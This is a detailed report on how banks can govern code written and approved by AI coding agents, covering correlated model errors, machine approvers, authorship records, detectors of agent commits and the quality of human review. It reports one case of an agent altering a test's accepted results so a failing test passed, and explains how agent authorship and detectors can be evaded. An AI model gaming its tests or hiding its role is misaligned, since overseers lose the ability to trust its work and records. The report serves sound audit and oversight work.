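| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 corrected its own work much better than a strict rule against self-review would suggest, but it did more harm than good when correcting Claude's. An approver only accepts or rejects a change, so in practice the solutions GPT-5.5 broke might show up as bad advice or false alarms. Still, the results suggest that a bank should choose a reviewer mainly for how well it reviews, and treat having a different vendor as a secondary advantage.

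That advantage may be shrinking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models and among models from the same company. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs written by 12 models to solve 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Letting three programs vote gave only 43 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and less than 30 per cent if one model had written all three.

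In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a second model that reads Asha's ambiguous request may misread it just as the first did. The reviewer, human or machine, would do better to start from the product team's original ticket. If the agent writes both the code and the tests from Asha's prompt, the tests may confirm the agent's own misunderstanding, so the bank would do better with tests that somebody else wrote from the ticket.

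People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In the 1986 experiment on which Ron and colleagues modelled theirs, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the program separately, and their versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Ben learned his trade in much the same way as Asha and sits near her, so human reviewers also fall short of the ideal, independent reviewer who lets only 4 per cent through.

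### Who answers for a machine's approval

The card industry's council advises against letting AI give management approvals because software cannot accept responsibility. That objection would apply even if a machine caught more defects than Ben. Nobody can discipline Copilot, and any explanation it gave a regulator would not bind anyone.

Defenders of automated approval can reply that a human accepted responsibility earlier, when a named person at the bank decided which changes the machine could approve, tested it, and signed the policy. On this view, the machine's approval carries out that person's decision. Before Rewind turned on Diff Vader, staff reviewed its repositories one by one to decide which paths would always need a human. They also wrote a risk assessment of 13 ways the system could fail.

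The reply works well for changes that a person can foresee. Meta lets engineers approve some automatic edits once, as a class, if a fixed program makes them without a language model. Later edits need no AI review, because whoever vetted the program knew what it would do. Meta does not allow this blanket approval for code that a model generates, so RADAR has to assess each change. The person who signed that policy accepted a method of judging changes without knowing which changes it would let through. Farrag and Saber make a similar distinction about Cursor's product, in which a machine judges the code under a threshold that a human set once, even though Cursor's terms leave the customer responsible for evaluating the code.

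Advance approval also becomes outdated when the model changes. One of Rewind's 13 risks is that a new version of the model could make worse judgments than the one the company tested, without anyone noticing. If the bank's policy owner signed in March and the vendor changed the model in June, the signature would cover a version no longer in use. Rewind reviews the system every quarter, and any instruction to ignore a type of finding expires after 90 days unless somebody justifies it again. The bank would need similar controls, owned by someone who does not also submit changes to the machine for approval.

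The policy also depends on correctly identifying where a change came from. By default, a human-written change is eligible for RADAR only if its risk score is in the lowest 5 per cent. For AI-written changes from a source with a strong safety record, the limit is the lowest 50 per cent. If Asha could submit her own code under that source's name, the looser limit would apply to it.

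## Whether the record of authorship can be trusted

A record of authorship can wrongly name Asha as the author of an agent's change, which hides the agent's role but still stops her from approving the change. If the record instead names an agent as the author of code she wrote, she may be able to approve her own work.

Researchers have mostly measured how often agents' code appears under human names, because it spoils the data they use to compare the two.

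### Agents' code under human names

A mathematics project by Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) is a rare case in which it is known for certain who wrote every commit in a repository. The project, described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to turn a hundred-page proof about quantum computation into code that a computer can check. Language models wrote all of the code and made all 2,778 commits up to 24 June 2026. Git's records identify an agent in only 788 of them (28.4 per cent), and the other 1,990 look like human work. Of the 788, 464 came from accounts named after agents, and 324 came from a person's account with a trailer naming an agent as co-author.

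Default settings explain much of the gap. In the early phase, agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own machines, used whatever name Git had stored there and added no trailer. The team later set up bot accounts and trailers. Agents also posted 782 replies to review comments under the researchers' accounts.

This was one research project with no regulator to satisfy, so 28.4 per cent is not an estimate for banks. But even though the researchers had no reason to hide the agents, anyone who saw only the repository would have concluded that people wrote most of the code.

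In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) looked for the same mistake in AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. AIDev labels 6,618 pull requests from popular projects as human. Ghaleb searched their text for explicit signs of an agent, such as a trailer naming one or a link to its session, and found them in 334, or 5.0 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed any agent that left no such sign.

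*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7,786,771 commits on the assumption that Claude Code adds its trailer to every commit it produces. Users can remove the trailer, so that figure is a minimum.

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute that the available evidence could not settle. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits carried an agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. If an auditor had similar doubts about Asha's code and the bank had kept no other records, the auditor would have to rely on her word.

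### Several writers and one author field

A pull request has one author, but several people and agents can add commits to it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. They classified each commit by the account that made it and by any marker in its message. Of 3,940 pull requests opened by Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code, only 54.1 per cent consisted entirely of commits they could attribute to an agent.

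The method counts an unmarked commit as human, so agents may have written some of the remaining 45.9 per cent alone. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues left out another 2,834 pull requests by OpenAI's agent, Codex, because its commits appear under the developer's login and fewer than 2 per cent carry any marker. The study therefore can't show how often people edit agents' pull requests. But the author field alone would mislead an auditor whether a person or an agent wrote the unmarked commits.

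Suppose Copilot opens the pull request for the fee change, and Ben notices the mistake with refunds and pushes his own correction to the same branch. Copilot is still the pull request's author. If the bank only checks that the author and the approver differ, Ben can approve lines that he wrote and nobody else has read. To catch this, the bank has to check who contributed each commit, but the author field on a commit is free text and may not name the person who wrote it.

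Merging can lose even that detail. Many teams use a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. The new commit has a single Git author field for both Copilot's work and Ben's correction, so the other party can be named only in a co-author trailer. The bank can still find the original commits if the platform keeps them with the pull request.

### What each kind of evidence proves

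Four kinds of evidence can connect a change to an agent. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, except that the strength of a session log depends on who keeps it.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who could omit or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text trailer | Someone or something put the agent's name in the commit message | Asha can remove or invent it before she pushes, and the agent can get it wrong |
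| Platform account | Which account pushed the code or opened the pull request | Asha can avoid it by running the agent under her own login, and anyone with the account's token can act in its name |
| Signature by the vendor's key | The vendor's service made this exact commit, and nobody has changed it since | Asha can't forge it, but she can copy the code into a new commit of her own |
| Session log | What the requester asked for and what the agent did | Asha, if it is on her machine; the vendor or the platform's administrators, if they host it |

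Whether a signature makes a commit's trailer more trustworthy depends on who signs. Copilot's signature is good evidence that the commit came from Copilot, but a signature made with Asha's own key would be valid whether the trailer was true or false.

Even a vendor's signature doesn't prove that the agent devised the code. Asha could paste a finished program into her prompt and tell Copilot to commit it. The commit would carry a genuine signature and name Copilot as its author, although Asha had written every line. Only the session log would reveal this, so a bank has the best evidence when a signed commit links to a log that Asha can't delete, as is possible with Copilot's cloud sessions.

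Proving that no agent was involved is much harder. If a commit has no trailer, bot account, vendor signature or session log, Asha may have written it by hand or copied it from a chat window. To show that people wrote certain code, a bank would have to control which AI tools its developers can use and keep records of that use.

Horikawa and colleagues advise projects that need to know about agent use to require disclosure, for example through a trailer that an automatic check looks for before the merge. This check would catch a developer who forgot the trailer, but not one who lied. The bank would also have to prevent agents from editing the check. In Lu and colleagues' project, an agent once changed the list of results a test would accept so that the failing test would pass. An audit found the edit fourteen minutes later, and the altered test never reached the main branch.

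### Disclosure rules and line-level records

The Linux kernel project relies on contributors to disclose their use of AI. Its documentation on AI coding assistants asks them to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and the model version. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Agents may not add this line, because only a human can certify that. The person who submits the code must review everything the agent generated and take responsibility for it.

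The rule suits dual attribution well because it gives the agent and the responsible human separate lines. But both lines are free text. A maintainer who receives a patch without an "Assisted-by" line cannot tell whether the contributor worked without an agent or ignored the rule. An "Assisted-by" line also covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show which parts the agent wrote.

Newer formats record authorship for each line of code. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed common format that any vendor's tools could read and write. For each file in a change, an Agent Trace record labels ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. For the fee change, it might attribute lines 42 to 67 to a particular Claude model and the refund correction below them to a human.

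Agent Trace would not meet a bank's needs by itself. The format has no field for a signature, so nothing in it prevents later edits. It also has no field for the name of the human contributor or the requester, although a vendor could put those names in the section for extra data. The field that identifies the commit is optional. The specification lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do when a developer rebases, which changes the commits that the records refer to.

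The proposal has prominent backers, but its specification is still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) announced in January that the company was joining Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules team and others in supporting it. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rated it "Assess" and reported early interest from teams that wanted better traceability.

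Git AI, one of the backers, makes a working open-source extension to Git that connects to the agents on a developer's machine. Each time an agent edits a file, the extension marks the lines that changed, and it marks the developer's own edits between agent runs as human. When the developer commits, the extension saves the results in a Git note, which is text attached to the commit but stored outside it. The note lists the agent, model and human author for each session and links to the full session, which Git AI keeps elsewhere.

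If Asha installed Git AI and asked an agent for the fee change, the note would therefore name both her and the agent. But anyone with the right access can edit a Git note without changing the commit. Git AI depends on this, because it has to rewrite its notes after a rebase or a squash merge. An auditor would need some other assurance that nobody had altered the notes improperly.

Git AI also has gaps. According to its documentation, it doesn't fully handle Git's command for moving files. According to an earlier version of the documentation, copying and pasting AI-written code lost the attribution, and using an automatic code formatter could cause an agent's lines to be recorded as human. Developers routinely do both, so a bank should test the current version of Git AI before relying on its line counts.

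The tool is also now part of OpenAI, according to Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production*. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired the founders to help show that Codex is worth its cost. The code remains open for inspection, but a bank that uses agents from several vendors may not want one of those vendors to control the tool that credits each agent's work, especially if that vendor wants the tool mainly to measure productivity.

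Smaller projects address some of the gaps. One of them, agentdiff, also records authorship by line and signs each record. As with a signed commit, the value of the signature depends on who holds the key. If the key is on Asha's machine, an auditor can detect changes other people made to a record after it was signed, but Asha could sign a false record herself.

Other tools keep the session instead of attributing lines. According to *Git AI*, an online comparison, git-memento preserves conversations and Entire.io preserves sessions. These records suit an auditor who wants to know what Asha asked for, but they are less helpful to an engineer who has found one faulty line and has to search a long conversation for its origin.

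TRACE, which is unrelated to Agent Trace, comes closer to what auditors usually want. The Linux Foundation took it on in August 2026 as an open standard for evidence of what an AI system ran and which policies were enforced. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* likens it to a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. Such a receipt could strengthen a session log because a bank would not have to rely on the vendor's word. It still wouldn't cover code from an agent that Asha ran outside the system.

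### Detecting an agent afterwards

If nobody recorded the agent at the time, a bank might try to recognise its work from the change itself. Ghaleb's AgenTag does this for whole pull requests, using the title and description, the commit messages, the added code and 41 measurements, such as the number of commits and the length of the messages. Ghaleb trained it on AIDev, which has 33,580 pull requests from five agents and the 6,618 labelled human.

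Ghaleb reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and have a maximum of 1. With explicit markers removed, AgenTag scored 0.96 at identifying which of the five agents had written a pull request, or 0.84 if each agent counts equally. It scored 0.89 at telling agents from humans in a sample with equal numbers of each. If its errors fell evenly on both groups, about 11 in every 100 labels would be wrong.

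To measure how much markers help, Ghaleb ran a version of the detector that used only the descriptions and commit messages. Removing the markers lowered its overall score only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.947, because most agents have recognisable habits. Copilot, for example, begins 97 per cent of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". But the score for Claude Code fell from 0.717 to 0.446, though this figure is less certain than the others because the sample included only 458 of its pull requests. A bank would most need a detector to work on agents that commit under the developer's own account, as Claude Code and Codex both do. Of the two, only Codex stayed easy to recognise, with a score of 0.983.

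The even mix of agents and humans also makes detection look easier than it is. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on commits in the proportions they found on GitHub. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 long-established public projects. They used signatures to label the work of five agents and hid those signatures from the detectors. Agents had written 5.9 per cent of the commits in the main test. The best detector, which relied on the words in the message and the code, ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86 per cent of the time. But only 33.2 per cent of the commits it flagged were written by agents, and it missed half of the agents' commits.

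Such a low figure is possible because human commits were so much more common. The detector wrongly flagged only about 6.3 per cent of them, but that came to more commits than all the agents' work it found. In general:

share of flags that are right = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of commits that agents wrote, r is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of human commits that it flags by mistake. Horikawa and colleagues' results give r = 0.497 and imply that f is about 0.063. A bank's agents may write far more than 5.9 per cent of its code, so the table also shows the case where they write half of it and the detector's error rates stay the same.

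| Out of 1,000 commits | Agents wrote 5.9 per cent | Agents wrote 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work, flagged | 29 | 249 |
| Human work, flagged | 59 | 31 |
| Agent's work, missed | 30 | 251 |
| Human work, not flagged | 882 | 469 |

At the bank where agents wrote half the code, 89 per cent of the flagged commits would be an agent's work. But more than a third of the unflagged commits would be too, so the detector would be of little use for showing that a person wrote a commit.

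These error rates are uncertain. The study counted a commit as human if it carried no recognised sign of AI, so some apparent false alarms may be the work of undisclosed agents. Commits whose AI signature the researchers hid may also differ from commits whose authors chose not to leave one. The projects were all public, so the results could be better or worse on a bank's private code.

A more capable model did not solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had no special training for the task, to judge a sample of commits. It found 71 per cent of the agents' commits, but at the proportions of agent and human commits on GitHub, only 15.4 per cent of the commits it flagged would have been written by agents.

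The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the amount of code changed. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages ran to 73 words and human ones to 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the best detector ranked Claude Code's commits above human ones only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asha could therefore hide an agent's work fairly well by asking it for short messages and small commits. She could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, since a team might simply prefer short messages.

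Detectors also perform poorly on agents missing from their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the best detector did little better than guessing on Claude Code's commits. Another detector, trained on data from June 2025 and not changed since, was much worse at recognising Copilot by May 2026 and had partly recovered by August. An auditor who ran it on the same kind of work in different months could get quite different results.

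Detection after the fact is therefore too unreliable to serve as audit evidence of who wrote a particular change. Detector results would not justify a finding that Asha had concealed an agent if they flagged her change, or support the bank's claim that she had worked without one if they did not. Ghaleb similarly describes the results of recognising unfamiliar agents as suited to "triage rather than adjudication". An auditor could reasonably use a detector to choose which commits to ask about, then check account records, signatures and session logs for evidence of who wrote them.

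## Whether an approval shows that a person judged the change

Suppose the records correctly show that an agent wrote the fee change, Asha requested it and Ben approved it. GitHub stores the same approval whether Ben spent half an hour working out what the code does to refunds or just clicked the button between two meetings.

Even before agents, approvals revealed little about a reviewer's thinking. Farrag and Saber recount that Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft in 2013 and found that only 14 per cent concerned defects, while 29 per cent suggested improvements to the code. McIntosh and colleagues later found more defects after release in components where reviewers had participated little in reviewing the changes. Agents make the problem worse because they give Ben more code to read, and that code may reach him without anyone having thought through each line.

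### What the terms require and what the records show

Farrag and Saber compared the contracts that make someone responsible for an agent's output with the technical documentation on what the tools enforce and record. They archived 121 items, including documentation for four agents (Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages on GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. At each event they looked for up to five things, which they call dimensions. The table shows these dimensions for Ben's approval of a change that Copilot wrote.

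| Dimension | What it covers | Ben's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may act | Someone other than Asha and the agent |
| Execution | Who acted, and under which identity | Ben, from his own account |
| Verification | Who must check, and whether anything forces the check | A human reviewer, if the bank has turned on the required-approvals rule |
| Consequence | Whether the terms make the provider or the user responsible | The user, for output in general |
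| Record | What evidence remains | An entry for a submitted review |

A second person classified the main controls without seeing the first set of labels, and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 on whether a control forces a check and 0.75 on who performs it. These figures are rough because they rest on 13 and 12 decisions, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.44 to 1 and 0.28 to 1. Both disagreements concerned GitHub's ban on Copilot approving or merging its own pull request. The second person could not find the relevant sentence in the archive because the page had failed to download. More than half the entries in the full map had no second reader.

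Several providers, including GitHub, Cursor and Anthropic, make the user responsible for checking what an agent produces. Farrag and Saber found no documented record at any of the nine events that would show the user had done so. The records show that an account committed code, submitted a review or merged a pull request, but not that anybody compared the new rounding rule with what the product team wanted.

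GitHub's audit log records even less. Its list of fields for a submitted review doesn't include whether the review approved the change, so an approval and a comment look the same there. The pull request shows the difference, and the required-approvals rule depends on it. But a bank that copied only the log into its archive would know that Ben had submitted a review, but not whether he had approved the change.

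The contracts don't help an auditor decide who should have checked a change. Farrag and Saber searched the 18 policy documents for words that name the nine events and found 70 uses, none of which referred to a step in developing software. "Assignment", for instance, meant transferring an agreement or a licence. The duty to check covers output as a whole and usually falls on the customer, so the bank has to decide whether Asha, Ben or the person who merges the change must do the checking.

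GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output, but three of its documents for enterprise customers contain no such requirement. One of those documents refers to Microsoft product terms, which Farrag and Saber did not retrieve. A bank with an enterprise contract therefore cannot assume that the vendor's terms require it to check output, and may owe that duty mainly to its regulators.

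### Forcing a check

Farrag and Saber first sorted controls on a single scale from enforced to advised to absent. Cursor's approving agent did not fit because it enforces a check that no person performs. They replaced the scale with a grid that records separately whether work must stop until a check happens and whether a person does the check.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
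| Work stops until the check happens | Required approvals; the click before Copilot's tests run | Cursor's approving agent; required automated tests |
| Work can continue without it | Advice to review before merging | Cursor's Bugbot; Devin Review |

A bank that wants a human judgement needs a control from the top left box, but that control only guarantees that a person acts. Ben can satisfy the required-approvals rule without opening the file. The top right box also groups fixed rules, such as a test that a £12.30 payment produces an 18 pence fee, with the judgement of Cursor's agent.

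Even the controls that force a check are mostly optional. Of the 18 controls that Farrag and Saber listed separately, 15 force a check, and firms can leave off, turn off or in some cases bypass 13 of those. The other two are GitHub's ban on Copilot approving or merging its own pull request, and a prompt from Devin before it deploys an application to its own hosting service. That hosting feature is turned off for enterprise organisations, so a bank would probably never see the prompt. The documentation describes no way to turn off GitHub's ban, but the ban only restricts the agent and does not make Ben read anything.

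Firms may also struggle to find out which controls are on by default. For nine of the 15 controls, Farrag and Saber had to infer the default, usually from an instruction to turn the control on. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, unless a person overrides the block. Anthropic states that sessions on several of its smaller plans start in this mode, but those on its Enterprise plan do not. A bank on the Enterprise plan would have to select auto mode or, better, enforce the same rule on GitHub.

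### Cursor's terms and Cursor's approver

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of its suggestions. Cursor also sells the agent that can evaluate a low-risk pull request and approve it. If the bank switched that agent on and it approved the fee change, the bank would still be responsible for the evaluation, even though Cursor's software had made it.

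The two do not necessarily conflict. On an ordinary reading of the contract, as Farrag and Saber point out, a customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it, just as the bank remains responsible when it delegates the work to Ben. Another clause makes users solely responsible for the results of a feature that runs code without manual review, but it does not mention approvals, and no other clause covers a product that approves changes.

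Nothing in the documented record of an approval shows whether a person or Cursor's software judged the change. GitHub's log can mark an actor as an AI agent, but Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that it does so for the shared service account behind Cursor's team automations. The bank would do better to keep its own list of software accounts and check each approver against it.

GitHub offered customers a similar arrangement 16 days after Farrag and Saber collected their documents, when it let Copilot's reviews count as approvals. Their findings can become outdated that quickly. The findings also describe what vendors have published, which may differ from what the products do or how firms use them. Farrag and Saber did not look for a dispute or an audit that had failed because a record was missing.

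Farrag and Saber's claims that something is absent also need care. They originally made eight claims that the documentation did not mention a particular control or record. Later readers refuted five, mostly by finding pages that the first reading had missed. The central claim, that no record shows the user's check, was not one of the eight and held up in further readings, but Farrag and Saber advise judging it with that high failure rate in mind.

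### What reviewers say they want

Documentation cannot show what Ben considers when deciding whether to approve a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 78.2 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

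| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and documents the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
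| Pauses the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when the code came from an AI, and less likely to accept tests as enough reason to approve it. This makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, since both may contain the same mistakes. Ben would learn something from running a refund test, but he would still have to work out the right amount himself.

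In the survey, 33.9 per cent of respondents wanted an explicit statement that someone could explain and maintain an AI-written change, about twice the 16.3 per cent who wanted one for a human-written change. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner was similar for both (12.6 per cent for AI-written changes and 13.8 per cent for human-written ones). Asha's name as requester therefore gives Ben only part of what he wants, because it does not show that she understands the code. Respondents also seemed to expect less from requesters than from human authors. While 70.9 per cent would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, only 50.0 per cent would ask the person who had prompted an AI.

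These are stated preferences, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Respondents always saw the question about human-written code first, on the same page as the one about AI, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Rahman and colleagues recruited partly through public GitHub projects and warn that regulated organisations may be underrepresented.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes another survey with a similar result and weakness. For all eight kinds of change in the survey, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even when automated tests had passed. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The question about AI again came second, and it asked specifically about a human explanation,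 so the paper reports these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

### What reviewers do

Public records are less reassuring than the surveys. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review on 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Many of those came from projects that may review few changes of any kind, so a fairer comparison uses only projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. In those projects, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of all agent-written pull requests and 31 per cent of all human-written ones, with unreviewed pull requests included in both totals.

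People were therefore about as likely to take part, but they did different things. On agents' pull requests, 26 per cent of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written ones. The study classed 66 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests as human review, compared with 94 per cent on human-written ones. Even that category includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A bank that measured oversight by counting human comments would count an order to an agent or a "thanks" the same as a careful objection to how the code rounds refunds.

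Review records can omit how a decision was made. Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests from a set that humans had reviewed. Of the merged requests, 15.4 per cent showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5 per cent showed no visible interaction. Of the rejected requests, a third had no observable reason for rejection. These figures do not capture people who read the code without commenting, so they do not measure how often people approve changes without reading them.

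According to Rahman and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers checked the code more carefully or that it needed more correction, so they are not clear evidence of better review.

Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers know which code is wrong. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. Some revisions were incorrect. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically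 supported effect.

That result is hard to reconcile with the surveys, in which practitioners reported much stricter standards for AI-written code. People may overstate their caution, or a label on one small revision may raise fewer doubts than a whole pull request from an agent, where the reviewer also has to consider who understands the code. An earlier laboratory study by Tang and colleagues did find an effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the study's 28 participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided. When told where the code came from, participants checked more, but their mental workload also rose. They were repairing short pieces of code and did not have to approve anything.

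A bank should therefore label agents' changes for the sake of the record, but not rely on the label to make Ben more careful. Given Singh and colleagues' finding on complexity, keeping each pull request simple is a better way to help him catch errors. If Asha asks for the rounding rule and a reorganisation of the fee code in one pull request, Ben is probably more likely to miss an error than if she asks for them in separate ones.

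GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests warns that readers have probably approved one without realising it. The guide cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code had more redundancy than human code, but that reviewers felt better about approving the agents' code. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said nearly the opposite about themselves. Agents tend to write tidy code, which may put Ben at ease even if he would tell a survey that he distrusts AI.

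The guide also sets out a ten-minute review. The reviewer spends about three minutes tracing the most important piece of logic from input to output, and most of the rest checking for weakened tests, duplicated code and security problems. If Asha's agents opened a dozen pull requests in a morning, Ben would need two hours to review them all, even with this routine. GitHub does not report how many defects the routine catches.

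### Supervisors and the human in the loop

Evidence like this gives supervisors reason to doubt a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an AI does before it takes effect. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. Their remarks concern AI in general, but applied to the fee code, they would shift attention from Ben's approval to the executive in charge of software changes, who would need to know how many errors get through and have the power to slow the agents down.

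Parts of the industry still favour the human check. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reports that speakers at a Bloomberg event in October emphasised keeping a person in the loop, though Bowie asks how long that will last. The officials' remarks also don't change the law, so a bank under Article 17 of the EU rules still needs independent approval for every change, even if its supervisor sees little value in an approval click.

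Overall accountability can be as unclear as an approval. In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime holds named executives accountable for parts of a financial firm. The Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in October (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). An executive who is accountable for all the bank's software but has no clear standard to meet may do no more than Ben does when he approves a change without reading it.

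The best reply to the officials is that a named approver can deter misconduct even if he is poor at finding mistakes. Suppose Ben reads one change in five closely and would notice penny-skimming code in 60 per cent of those. His chance of stopping any one bad change is then 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent. That would be a poor check on honest errors, since 88 per cent would get past him. But a 12 per cent chance of losing her job and facing prosecution might well stop Asha from trying, provided she can't predict which changes he will read closely. If she tried three times, he would have about a 32 per cent chance (1 − 0.88³) of catching her at least once.

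Asha has much less to fear from an executive who sees only monthly error rates, because code that skims fractions of a penny may never show up as an error. She would also find it harder to recruit Ben than to avoid the executive's notice. These numbers are invented, and deterrence depends on how Asha judges the risk, but they show why evidence that reviewers miss many defects is not enough to decide whether a bank should keep the reviewers.

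A named approver also gives the bank someone to question. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Alami and colleagues, who conducted 16 interviews and simulated reviews in focus groups. Alami and colleagues found that peer review can turn one developer's responsibility into the team's shared responsibility, and that an AI reviewer disrupts this because it cannot be accountable in return. If Ben approves the fee change and customers complain, he and Asha both have to explain it.

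That benefit can turn into unfairness. Farrag and Saber point to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. Ben would be in that position if the bank gave him 40 agent-written changes a day and then disciplined him for missing a faulty one. His name is fair evidence of responsibility only if he had the time to read the change, the skill to judge it and the freedom to refuse it. The accountable executive is responsible for ensuring those conditions, so the bank needs both the approver and the executive the officials have in mind.

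### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test is to plant known defects in pull requests and count how many the approvers catch. The bank could randomly assign the same altered changes to human reviewers, a machine approver, or the person who requested the code. Some defects should resemble honest mistakes that pass the tests, such as incorrectly rounded refunds, and others should imitate fraud. A separate control would have to stop every planted defect from reaching the protected branch, even if the reviewer approved it.

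The bank would need a fair number of them. To detect a difference between two catch rates in four trials out of five, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the approximate number of planted defects for each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. If people catch 60 per cent of the defects and the machine catches 50 per cent, each group needs about 385 reviews. If the rates are 60 and 40 per cent, each needs about 95. The formula treats each review as independent, so a bank that used the same few reviewers repeatedly would need more.

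Review time would help to interpret the results. If Ben approved a 900-line change 20 seconds after opening it, he didn't read it. A long review time doesn't prove that he did, because he may have left the page open while he had lunch. Recording the time would still be better than having Ben tick a box to certify that he has read the code, since he could tick it just as quickly as he clicks "approve".

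Meta already records how long reviewers spend looking at code changes. Its system for recommending reviewers, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026), chooses them partly by how long they have spent looking at an author's changes in the past 90 days. Meta also ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes that a model had rated among the riskiest 5 per cent. For some of these, it assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Those changes received more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 per cent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 per cent.

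The trial shows that a large firm can test a review rule on live work without slowing everyone down. It did not examine agents' code separately, and a lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer defects. A bank could use the same method, measuring defects found after release, to find out whether a second human approval on agents' changes is worth the extra work.

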